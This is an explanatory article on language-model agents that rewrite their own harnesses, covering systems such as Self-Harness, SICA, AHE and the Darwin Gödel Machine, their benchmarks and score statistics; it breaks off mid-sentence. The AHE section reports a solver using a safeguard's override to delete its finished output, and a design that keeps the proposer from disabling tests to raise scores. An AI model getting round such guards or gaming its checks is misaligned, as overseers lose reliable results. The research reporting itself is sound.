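# Self-improving language-model agents that rewrite their own procedures, and whether their gains compound with better models

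## What is a self-improving agent, and what does it rewrite?

A language-model agent is a program that carries out tasks by repeatedly calling a language model and acting on its replies. Self-improving agents also use records of their earlier runs to rewrite the instructions, notes, tools and code around the model, while the model itself stays unchanged. Researchers measure the gains by running the agent on a fixed set of tasks before and after the revisions. It is harder to determine whether these gains compound, especially when a better model replaces the old one.

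A language model takes in text and returns text, which *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) writes as y = LM(c), where c is the context (everything the model receives as input) and y is the output. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers the developer sets during training. The model keeps nothing between calls, so a second call reflects the first only if a program copies the earlier text into the new context.

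Such a model can produce the text of a command, but it cannot run one. The smallest useful agent adds a loop that can:

```
context = instructions + task
repeat:
    reply = model(context)
    if reply contains no command: return reply and stop
    output = run(the command in reply)
    context = context + reply + output
```

Suppose the task is to fix a program that prints the wrong date. The model's first reply might contain a command to list the files in the folder. The loop runs the command and appends the list to the context. The model uses the list to choose a file, and its next reply contains a command to open it. A few rounds later, the model issues a command to edit a line and another to run the program again. When the date comes out right, the model replies with a plain sentence and no command, and the loop ends.

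Working research agents can be nearly this small. For example, mini-swe-agent, which *You don't need long context* (2026) uses for programming tasks, runs one command at a time and appends each command and its result to the conversation. The loop in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) also checks the size of the context after each result and, if it has passed a limit, compacts the context before calling the model again.

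The harness is everything in the agent except the model. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) puts this as "Agent = Model + Harness". An agent can therefore be written as a pair (M, H), where M is the base model and H is the harness, which some papers call the scaffold. Papers disagree about what counts as a harness. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, requires a loop, tools, active management of the context, and at least one control (such as a limit or an automatic check) that works whether or not the model follows instructions. The six-line loop above lacks the last two. A looser definition is more convenient for studying self-improvement, because an agent may start from a loop that simple. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* defines the harness too broadly, counting even the choice of model as part of it. That would make it impossible to ask how the value of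 H depends on M, so the choice of model belongs with M.

### What the agent can change

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, divide the harness into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Skills, which they treat separately, are reusable routines that an agent can store in any of those places. For the agent with the date bug, the possible rewrites look like this:

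| Part of the harness | What it is | A possible rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Standing instructions at the start of the context | Add: "run the program again before you finish" |
| Memory | Notes that outlast a single task | Record that this project stores its dates in UTC |
| Tools | Programs the model can call | Add a search command that returns only matching lines |
| Skill | A stored routine for a recurring job | Save the steps for reproducing a date bug, with a script |
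| Control code | The loop itself | Reject a final reply until the tests pass |

All of this is text, which language models are good at editing. Pan and colleagues tested how much of a harness can be plain prose. In one coding agent, they replaced about 60,000 tokens of code and related files (a token is a word or a piece of one) with a 2,900-token document in English. The same model solved 73% of a set of bug-fixing tasks with the document, against 67% with the original code, but the prose version used roughly eight times as much input text per task.

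Changing the weights requires training, which Ren and colleagues describe as slower and more expensive than editing the harness, with effects that spread through everything the model does. A harness edit takes effect at once, and anyone can undo it by restoring the old file. People who rent a model over the internet and have no access to its weights can also make one. Some systems change both, but "self-improvement" below means a change to H with M fixed, unless noted otherwise.

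Not every change to H counts. Ren and colleagues require that the change last and that the agent's own runs drive it. With the weights fixed, their definition comes to this:

H(t+1) = U( H(1), …, H(t); E(M, H(t)) )

Here E runs the current agent on some tasks and records the transcripts, error messages and scores, and U turns those records into a new harness. An agent that hits an error and tries another command is adapting, but that doesn't count as self-improvement here because its context disappears when the task ends. If a programmer thinks of a better prompt independently, the change lasts, but it doesn't count either because the agent's runs did not produce it. Harness evolution is the process of running U repeatedly without a person making the edits.

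### From proof to testing

That formula does not guarantee that H(t+1) is better than H(t), and early thinking about self-improving machines hardly dealt with the problem. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design better machines still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow, but he offered no mechanism. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) supplied one with a very strict check. A Gödel machine is a program containing a proof searcher, which looks for a rewrite together with a proof that making it now yields more expected reward than leaving the code alone. The program applies a rewrite only after finding such a proof, and the rewrite may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. The value of leaving the code alone includes the chance of finding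 a better rewrite later, so a rewrite that passes is the best available relative to the machine's axioms and resources.

But the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. That rules out nearly everything of interest here, since nobody knows how to prove that an extra sentence in a prompt will help a language model fix bugs. Once models could write usable code, researchers replaced the proof with a test. Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) edit the agent, run it on a set of tasks and score the results. Testing takes far less work than proof, but it gives a much weaker guarantee because it covers only the tasks in the test and luck affects the score.

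### The benchmarks

Three sets of tasks come up repeatedly in this research. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from the public records of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its change satisfies tests it has not seen. OpenAI released the set in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. Every leading model it examined could also reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, which means that the models had been trained on them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now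 labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Much of the research on self-improving agents still relies on SWE-bench Verified. Comparing two harnesses on one model is safer than comparing two models, because the model has memorised the same answers in both runs. Memorisation can still skew the comparison if one harness elicits more of those answers than the other.

Terminal-Bench gives an agent tasks, such as compiling a program or training a small model, to complete by typing commands. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks. Each comes with an instruction, an isolated computing environment, automatic tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). An agent's score is the share of tasks it solves.

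ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. Its score, Relative Human Action Efficiency or RHAE, rewards finishing a level in few moves. If a good but not exceptional human player needed *h* actions for a level and the agent needed *a*, the level score is

min( 1.15, (h/a)² )

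in the official scoring program, as *VISTA* (2026) gives it. (The benchmark's own paper, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), prints the formula with the cap inside the square, which does not fit its stated maximum of 115% per level.) An agent that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero and later levels weigh more, so in a five-level game the last level counts five times as much as the first. The score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and the overall result is the average over all games. An agent can therefore raise its RHAE without finishing a single new level: going from twice the human number of actions to the same number lifts a level from 25% to 100%.

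ARC-AGI-3 also shows how much a harness can matter. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better once the harness kept its earlier reasoning between moves and compacted long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared two harnesses on a newer model. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a minimal harness that carried forward only the model's own notes, and 98.6% with one that preserved its reasoning. At the "low" setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. People wrote these harnesses, so the results are not yet evidence of self-improvement, but they do show how much an agent might gain from a better harness. They also leave almost no room to measure further gains on this benchmark for the strongest models.

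A harness that greatly improves performance on one task may not help on another. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a purpose-built harness, the score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. For coding, *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, conjectures that about 90 lines of Python around a leading model would match mini-swe-agent, and that further gains would depend mostly on the model.

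### Reading the scores

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a system that automatically revised a coding agent's harness and raised its Terminal-Bench 2 score from 69.7% to 77.0% without changing the model. This gain of 7.3 percentage points means the agent solved about 10% more tasks than before, or failed about 24% fewer. These three measures can rank two improvements differently, so it matters which one a claim uses.

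Scores of this kind are usually pass@1, the average chance that a single attempt solves a task. Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. An agent that solves each task half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@5 of about 97%, so comparing one agent's pass@1 with another's pass@5 is misleading.

A confidence interval expresses how far luck could have moved a score. Researchers construct a 95% interval so that, over many repetitions of the experiment, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. For a share *p* of *n* independent tasks solved, the usual approximation is

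p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

At a score of 75%, this gives an interval of about 4 points either way on 500 tasks and about 9 points on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench. The interval is wider when researchers hold some tasks back for a final test. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) uses 36 of the 89 tasks for development and 53 for the final test, where the interval is about 12 points either way. By this rough rule, a gain of 7.3 points on 89 tasks could be luck. Comparing the two harnesses task by task usually narrows the interval, as does averaging several runs, but more runs cannot make up for a small or unrepresentative set of tasks.

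### Three meanings of "compound"

The question of whether gains from self-improvement compound is really several questions. Write S(M, H) for the score of model M in harness H.

One question is whether gains build up over rounds of revision, so that S(M, H(t)) keeps rising as *t* grows instead of levelling off after the first few edits. For gains to compound as interest does, each round would also have to make later rounds more productive. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that repeated optimisation does not by itself show that this is happening.

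Another question is whether gains are larger for stronger models. If H₀ is the starting harness and H* the evolved one, the gain for model M is S(M, H*) − S(M, H₀). This question does not involve the number of rounds.

Another question is how a better harness combines with other improvements, such as dividing the work among several agents or training the model further. Two changes that each add 5 points on their own might add 15 together, or 10, or barely more than 5 if both fix the same weakness.

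Gains that build up over rounds of self-improvement may not carry over to another model. A harness full of workarounds for one model's recurring errors might improve for ten rounds in a row and then add nothing to a model that doesn't make those errors.

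## How does an agent revise its own procedures, step by step?

Most systems for harness evolution repeat the same cycle. The agent attempts a set of tasks with its current harness, and the system saves a score and a trace for each attempt. A trace is the full record of the model's replies, the commands it issued and their output. A language model then looks for the causes of the failures and writes an edit to the harness. Finally, the system runs the agent with the edited harness and uses the new scores to decide whether to keep the edit.

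Self-Harness, a system from June 2026, carries out this round with few extra components. One model both attempts the tasks (as solver) and writes the edits (as proposer). Its developers tested it with three models (MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-5) on Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Verified and AppWorld. In AppWorld, the agent does everyday tasks across simulated apps, such as a payment service or a music player, and automatic tests then check the apps' state.

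### One round in Self-Harness

The seed harness has a short prompt and basic tools for handling files and running commands. One Python file holds the settings that the proposer may change, including instructions for starting a task and recovering from an error, and a limit on tool calls. The model, the benchmark's tests and the computing budget stay fixed. Before the first round, the developers divide the tasks into search tasks and held-out tasks, and the proposer sees traces from the search tasks only.

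In the first step of the round, which the developers call weakness mining, the model looks for failures that recur across the traces. With MiniMax M2.5 on Terminal-Bench, the main failures were ending a run without producing the required file, formatting the content of tool calls incorrectly, and getting stuck in a loop of tool calls.

Next, the model proposes several small edits, each aimed at one pattern. The seed harness may have contributed to the missing files, because it told the agent to start by finding "the smallest relevant edit surface". That is sensible advice for fixing a bug, but many Terminal-Bench tasks ask for a new file. The edited instruction told the agent to identify the required output and "create an initial version of that artifact as early as possible". Another edit switched on a control that the seed harness had left off:

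```
- "enabled": False
+ "enabled": True
- "max_total_tool_messages": None
+ "max_total_tool_messages": 50
```

This limit came with a note telling the model to stop repeating the failed approach, summarise the evidence so far, take the smallest remaining step and run one check. In one task, which asked for a token count from part of a dataset, MiniMax M2.5 with the seed harness kept exploring the data and finished without an answer file. With the edited harness, it found the right part of the data, computed the count, wrote the file and read it back before stopping.

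In the last stage, Self-Harness tests each candidate edit on both groups of tasks, with two attempts per task. Write P_search(H) and P_held(H) for the number of passes with harness H. The system accepts a candidate H′ only if

P_search(H′) ≥ P_search(H) and P_held(H′) ≥ P_held(H),

with a strict increase in at least one of them. An edit that gains five passes on the search tasks and loses one on the held-out tasks therefore fails. If several compatible edits qualify in the same round, the system merges them into the next harness.

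This rule rejects edits that gain passes in one group by losing them in the other, but it can accept useless edits by luck. If an edit has no effect, chance is about as likely to raise each group's count as to lower it, so the edit has at least an even chance of not losing passes in any one group. If luck affects the two groups independently, somewhat more than a quarter of useless edits would get through.

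The held-out pass rates before and after evolution were:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

These figures come from the latest full text of the Self-Harness paper; the abstract posted earlier gives different results. All nine scores rose, but the acceptance rule made it almost impossible for a score to fall. The proposer never saw the held-out tasks, but their results helped decide which edits were kept, so those tasks are not an independent final test.

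The size of the gains also varies a lot. GLM-5 gained only one pass in 66 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, but 66 passes in 180 attempts on AppWorld, which is too many to be luck. Its final AppWorld harness added two main rules: read every page of results before changing anything, and return an empty answer when the task requires only an action. In one payment task, the seed agent had read only the first page of transactions and given an unrequested written answer. The first rule would help with almost any app, but the second is closer to a convention of the benchmark, so some of the gain may not carry over to other work.

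### Four other designs

Other systems keep the general idea but change what the proposer may read or edit, or the rule for keeping an edit. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, let an agent called SICA edit its own source code. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, gave the proposer the complete records of every earlier attempt. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (AHE) attaches a prediction to each edit and checks it in the next round. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, skipped the separate rounds and had the agent write new tools while working on a task.

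| System | What the agent may edit | Same model as proposer and solver? | Feedback | What decides acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Harness | Settings in one file | Yes | Traces and test results from search tasks | No loss in either group of tasks and a gain in at least one |
| SICA | Its whole Python codebase | Yes, with a second model for hard reasoning | Earlier agents and their results | Every version stays; the best one writes the next |
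| Meta-Harness | A one-file program | Usually not | Code, scores and traces of all earlier harnesses | A validity check, then a comparison of scores |
| AHE | Seven types of component | Yes | Written diagnoses, raw traces and verdicts on past edits | Edits go live first; the system reverts those that fail |
| Live-SWE-agent | Scripts it writes during a task | Yes | Command output from the current task | No test; the agent decides what to use |

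### What the proposer can read

The traces from a single evaluation can be far longer than a model's context, so many earlier systems reduced them to a score or a short summary. Lee and colleagues estimate that these systems worked with 100 to 30,000 tokens of feedback per step. One evaluation in their most demanding setting can produce 10 million. Meta-Harness keeps everything in a folder, and its proposer, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running Opus 4.6, searches the folder with ordinary commands. In that setting, the proposer opened a median of 82 files per round and referred to more than 20 earlier harnesses.

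To test whether the raw traces mattered, Lee and colleagues ran the search with three levels of access. The solver model, GPT-OSS-120B, had to sort text into categories, for example by predicting a disease from a description of symptoms.

| What the proposer could read | Median harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
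| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

These scores come from the search tasks, which tends to inflate the best harness's score. The 15-point gap between the medians is more reliable, because a median does not depend on one lucky candidate. The summaries were almost useless here because a summary must omit details before anyone knows which ones will explain the failure.

The search on Terminal-Bench shows how the proposer can use a long history. Two early candidates combined structural fixes with prompt changes, and both scored worse than the starting point. In its notes, the proposer blamed the prompt changes that the two had in common, and it then tested the structural fixes without them. It could hardly have made that comparison if it had seen only the latest score. After more losses, it switched to a safer edit that only added to the existing harness, and this edit became the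 best candidate of the run.

Meta-Harness doesn't prescribe which earlier harness to start from. It checks that each new candidate runs correctly with the rest of the system, then fully evaluates those that pass and adds them to the folder. At the end, it returns the Pareto frontier. When the goals are high accuracy and short contexts, a harness is on the frontier if no other harness does at least as well on both and better on one.

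For text classification, Lee and colleagues held back separate test sets until the search was over. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 they used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score, arguing that the benchmark was too small and expensive to split. With Opus 4.6 as solver, the harness they found scored 76.4%. Terminus-KIRA, one of the two hand-built harnesses the search started from, scored 74.7%, a difference of about one and a half tasks. With the weaker Haiku 4.5, the scores were 37.6% and 33.7%. Their checks for leaked task names and other overfitting could catch an edit written for one task, but not one that did well on these 89 tasks by luck.

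Later versions of the loop add some restraints that the original lacks. *HERO* (2026), which reran Meta-Harness with GPT-5 as proposer, kept the initial harness whenever no candidate beat it. *MoMHa* (2026) scores safety and token use alongside accuracy, and allows the proposer only one structural change per round, chosen from a fixed list. Making one change at a time makes it easier to tell why the score rose or fell.

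### An agent that edits its own source code

SICA's proposer has much more freedom. The same program that solves the benchmark problems also edits its own code, including its prompts and tools. Robeyns and colleagues hoped that a better coding agent would also make better edits in later rounds.

In each round, SICA runs the newest version on the benchmarks and stores the results. The best version so far then writes the next one. "Best" here means the highest utility, which combines the benchmark score (from 0 to 1) with cost and time per problem:

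U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

If the agent reaches the 300-second limit on a problem, SICA stops it and halves the utility. Price and speed weigh heavily in this formula. An agent that gave up on every problem instantly and for free would have a utility of 0.5, the same as one that solved every problem for $10 in just under 300 seconds.

A version with a bad edit stays in the archive as an example of what not to do, but only the version with the highest utility so far writes the next one. This approach avoids the need to design an acceptance test, but it makes the measured scores erratic.

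Robeyns and colleagues ran the loop for 15 rounds at a cost of about $7,000. Most of the agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a sub-agent for difficult reasoning used OpenAI's o3-mini. (A sub-agent is a separate run of a model, with its own context, that the main agent starts for part of a job.) At first, SICA could change a file only by overwriting all of it, but it soon wrote tools to edit selected lines. In round 9, it added a tool that finds where a program defines a given name.

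On a random subset of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SICA's score rose from 17% to 53%. The score fluctuated between rounds, from 44% in round 12 to 27% in round 13, 53% in round 14 and 51% in the last round. The 95% interval for 50 tasks is about 14 points either way, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the whole rise. But 53% was the highest of 16 scores on the same tasks, so it probably overstates what the agent could do.

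The time limit may also explain some of this gain. Five minutes is short for a SWE-bench problem, so a slow agent can fail one that it would have solved with more time. Robeyns and colleagues say that much of the early improvement came from faster file editing and lower costs. With a generous time limit, the agent might have started well above 17% and had less room to improve.

SICA gained little on two sets of hard questions, AIME 2024 in mathematics and GPQA Diamond in science. The main agent often passed the question to o3-mini. At a high reasoning setting, o3-mini alone scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA, while SICA averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning aids SICA added to itself interrupted a model that already reasoned well.

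Being free to edit everything didn't give the agent a steady supply of good ideas. It kept proposing variations on its early ideas. If it fixated early on something unhelpful, such as caching open files, its later suggestions were often worse too. Each poor idea led to a long editing session and then an even more expensive benchmark run.

### Checking an edit against a prediction

AHE gives its proposer less freedom than SICA but more than Self-Harness. It divides the harness into seven types of component: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware, skills, sub-agents and long-term memory. Middleware is code that runs between the model and its tools, for example to add a warning after a risky command. The components are in separate files, so the system can reverse one edit without affecting the rest. The proposer cannot edit the benchmark's tests, the run records or the model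 settings, so it cannot raise its score by disabling a test or giving the model more reasoning time.

AHE starts from a seed harness with a single tool for running commands, and each round goes as follows:

1. The solver attempts all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks twice.
2. The system compares the results with the predictions attached to the previous edits, and reverts edits that did not work.
3. A separate agent, the Agent Debugger, writes a report on each task and an overview of the common failures.
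4. The proposer reads the overview, opens reports or raw traces where it needs more detail, and edits the harness.
5. For each edit, the proposer records the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks that should start to pass and the tasks that the edit might break.

An AHE edit therefore takes effect before anyone has tested it. This saves computation because one benchmark run both tests the last edits and supplies evidence for the next ones, whereas Self-Harness has to run the tasks again for every candidate. The idea of undoing self-modifications predates language models. Ren and colleagues describe a 1990s algorithm that backtracked over a program's changes to itself to keep its long-term rewards accelerating.

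One sequence of edits shows why a proposer might prefer code to advice. In an image-rendering task, the solver produced a correct file, checked it, and then deleted it while tidying up. The prompt already advised against destroying finished work. The proposer added clearer rules and also changed the command tool to block any command that would delete the output after a successful final check. After these edits, the solver passed the task in two of two attempts, up from zero of two.

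That guard had an override. On another task, the solver set up a working web server, then used the override to delete the page before the benchmark could test it. By then the overall score had fallen from 75.8% to 73.0%. The proposer kept the guard but closed the loophole and strengthened some warnings in the middleware. The score in the next evaluation was 77.0%, the highest of the run.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* also tested four of the evolved components by putting each alone into the seed harness, which scored 69.7%. Long-term memory raised the score to 75.3%, the tools to 73.0% and the middleware to 71.9%, while the new system prompt lowered it to 67.4%. Differences this small on 89 tasks could be partly luck, but they are consistent with the deleted-image case, where a written warning had failed and a block in the tool worked.

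The proposer's predictions were useful only for tasks that an edit would fix. About 34% of the tasks it expected to fix did start to pass, and these made up 51% of all the tasks that started to pass. Random guessing would have given about 7% and 11%. For tasks that an edit would break, both figures were between 11% and 12%, against about 5% for random guessing, so the proposer missed roughly eight out of nine breakages. This is a weakness when several edits go live together, because an unexpected failure does not show which edit caused it. A test like the one in Self-Harness can catch such failures without predicting them.

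(The published pseudocode for AHE also contains an apparent slip. When a harness gets the best score so far, the code saves the next revision, which the system has not yet tested.)

AHE also uses knowledge from outside its own runs. During the first round, another agent reads the source code of the software framework and searches the web for the methods of leading coding agents, especially those with high Terminal-Bench scores. It turns its findings into skills, which the proposer may later keep, change or remove. This is a practical way to start, but it makes the gain harder to interpret, because some of the improvement may come from techniques that human engineers had already worked out for the same benchmark.

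### Writing tools in the middle of a task

Live-SWE-agent builds on mini-SWE-agent, the small command-running loop, which it keeps unchanged. Xia and colleagues expanded the first prompt to include instructions for writing tools, and added a short message after each command's output that asks the model to consider whether a new tool would help. A tool is a script that the agent saves and runs like any other program.

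Some of these scripts replace awkward standard commands. For example, `sed`, which substitutes text in a file, reports success even if it finds nothing to replace, so a model can wrongly conclude that it has fixed the code. The agent wrote a tool that prints a warning in that case. Other scripts are useful only for the problem at hand. While working on a library catalogue, the agent wrote a script to display files in MARC, a format for publication records that ordinary text commands handle badly. Nobody would include such a script in a general-purpose harness, and the agent could hardly have known that it needed one before looking at the problem.

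On the full SWE-bench Verified set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 70.6% of the problems with plain mini-SWE-agent and 75.4% with Live-SWE-agent, while the average cost per problem rose from $0.56 to $0.68. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 74.2% to 77.4%. Live-SWE-agent needed no search beforehand, whereas Xia and colleagues put the cost of one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine at about $22,000.

They also tested the parts of the method on 50 problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent solved 62% without tool writing, 64% with only the initial instructions, and 76% with both the instructions and repeated reminders. The reminders seem to matter, but the total gain of 14 points is nearly three times the 4.8 points on the full benchmark, so this small sample probably exaggerates the effect.

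Without an acceptance test, nothing stops a model from writing bad tools. GPT-5-Nano fell from 44% to 14% on the same 50 problems because it misunderstood the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in a loop. Each problem starts without the scripts from the last one, so neither the damage nor the benefits carry over. Under Ren and colleagues' definition, this is adaptation and not yet self-improvement. Xia and colleagues propose saving useful tools as skills for later tasks, and the agent would then need a way to decide which to keep.

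## Why do some systems keep many versions of the agent?

SICA always uses its best version so far to write the next one. This approach can get stuck, because some improvements take two edits and the first one makes the agent worse. Suppose an agent that solves 40% of its tasks gains a new tool for editing single lines of a file. Its prompt still describes the old tool, so the model calls the new one incorrectly and the score falls to 35%. A second edit, to the prompt, would raise the score to 50%. A system that edits only its best version goes back to the 40% agent and may never reach the 50% version.

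A version can also become the parent through luck. If dozens of versions attempt the same 60 tasks, one will probably score several points above its real ability. It then remains the parent until another version beats its inflated score.

Keeping weaker versions and sometimes editing one of them helps with both problems. Like SICA, the systems below keep an archive of old versions, but they can choose any archived version as the parent of a new one.

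### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system (DGM for short) that works roughly like this:

```
archive = {seed agent}
repeat 80 times:
    parent   = random draw from archive, weighted by score and children
    proposal = one general improvement, suggested by a failure of the parent
    child    = copy of parent, after parent edits the code to add the improvement
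    score    = result of child on benchmark tasks
    if child runs and can still edit code: add child and score to archive
```

The seed agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of a failed task, the agent's attempted fix and the results of the hidden tests. It is instructed to propose an improvement that would help on any project. The parent agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then makes the change.

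An agent that has a score of α (from 0 to 1) and *n* working children gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of becoming the next parent is its share of the total weight. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents with few children. A childless agent at 50% has a weight of 0.5, about ten times the weight of a childless agent at 20%. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight drops to 0.05 and the two are about equally likely to be chosen.

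Testing happens in stages to save money. Each child attempts 10 tasks, and those that can still edit code go on to 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent that scores above 40% and ranks in the top two then attempts another 140. A working child can enter the archive even with a low score.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the agent can rewrite its prompts, tools and control code, but not the model's weights, the benchmark, the step that proposes changes, or the rules for choosing which versions to modify and which new versions to keep. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the DGM by making the proposal step editable too.

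After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. Another agent was evolved on Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages. Its score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the subset that guided the search, but the gain was nearly a third smaller on the full set, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the one evolved there. Many of its changes were therefore useful beyond the original tasks. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

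Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A system that always edited the best version would have abandoned both. Edits along this lineage let the agent view selected lines of a file, replace an exact piece of text, and try again if its fix was empty or changed only test files. Either low score may also have been bad luck in testing, with the agent no worse than its parent. Even then, the archive was useful because it kept one bad measurement from ending the lineage.

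Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with parts of the method removed or changed:

| Search method | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edit the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Seed agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edit the latest working agent (no archive) | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The last row makes the archive look more valuable than it probably is. Without an archive, the system accepts every edit that leaves the agent working, however low its score, so it doesn't select for better agents. The DGM also beat a stronger alternative, always editing the best agent, by 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. Those gaps are uncertain. A SWE-bench agent that scored below 40% never reached the 200-task test, so its score has a 95% interval of at least 12 points either way. On Polyglot, three runs of the full DGM averaged 40.7%,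 with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but each alternative has only one reported score.

The row in which the seed agent makes every edit tests self-modification. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the agents generated by the full DGM could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the seed agent made every edit. The full system therefore had more working agents to choose from, which could explain some of its lead even if its individual edits were no better.

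### How much the archive contributes

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) reanalysed the DGM's public logs and found that the system's edits were almost as likely to do harm as good. On SWE-bench, a typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6, and scores rose by 1.1 points on average. The edits weren't especially good at fixing the failures that prompted them. Across 145 edits, they repaired the failure shown to o1 8.3% of the time and the parent's other failures 11.6% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The proposals were often very general. For example, three different failures in two projects led to the same suggestion, a tool for changing a range of lines.

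To explain the 30-point rise, he simulated the search with edits that had no effect on average but varied about as much as the real ones. With the DGM's rules for choosing parents and keeping children, the best agent in the median simulation scored 51%, against 50% in the real run. When the simulation always edited the latest working agent, the best score was 24%, against a real 23%. Selection alone can therefore produce a rise this large, because the system generates many changes and is more likely to choose better agents as parents. The simulation took its settings from the same runs, so it doesn't rule out other explanations. But it shows that the score can rise for a long time even if later edits are no better than early ones, so the rise alone isn't evidence that gains compound.

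This still leaves open whether an archive is better than always editing the best version. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared 30 search methods on three mathematical problems, such as packing circles into a space, using four models and more than 3.1 million model outputs. Each method had the same budget for a given model and problem. Choosing parents from a larger group of top solutions gave no significant gain over always editing the best one. Sometimes choosing any earlier solution as the parent helped in some cases and hurt in others. These results suggest that the value of an archive depends on the model and the problem. They draw on far more repeated runs than the DGM experiments, but they may not carry over to agents, because the programs were solutions to mathematical problems and did not edit themselves.

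### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

The DGM rates each potential parent by its own score. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that the system should instead estimate how good the parent's descendants are likely to become. A mediocre agent with well-organised tools that are easy to extend might have better descendants than an agent that scores well because of a shortcut that later edits can't build on.

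To check this, they compared each agent's score in completed searches with the best score among its descendants. On SWE-bench, the correlation was 0.29 for the DGM and 0.44 for SICA, where 1 would be perfect prediction. On Polyglot, it was 0.38 and 0.27. Measurement noise probably weakens these correlations, since many scores come from only a few dozen tasks. An agent's score still helps somewhat to predict its children's scores. In the DGM's SWE-bench run, He found that a parent with a score 10 points higher had children that scored about 6.5 points higher on average.

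The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) uses the results of whole families. A clade, in biology, is an ancestor together with all its descendants. The clade metaproductivity of an agent *a* is the expected score of the best agent in its clade at the end of the search:

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) over all a′ in the final clade of a ]

where U(a′) is the success rate of agent a′. Wang and colleagues prove that a system with exact knowledge of CMP could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that finding proofs costs nothing, and that every self-modification costs the same.

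Nobody can know CMP exactly during a search, so the HGM estimates it from the tests so far:

estimated CMP(a) = passes in the clade / all tests in the clade

The estimate averages past results, whereas CMP concerns the best future result, so the proof does not apply to the estimate. The HGM reduces the difference by testing promising agents more often, which gives them more influence on the average. Wang and colleagues compared each agent's estimate with its best descendant's score, leaving the branch containing that descendant out of the estimate. The two correlated at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, with more weight given to agents that had been tested more. Without the weighting, the SWE-bench correlation was 0.51, not far above 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the DGM.

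To choose a parent, the HGM uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs. For each agent, it draws a random number from

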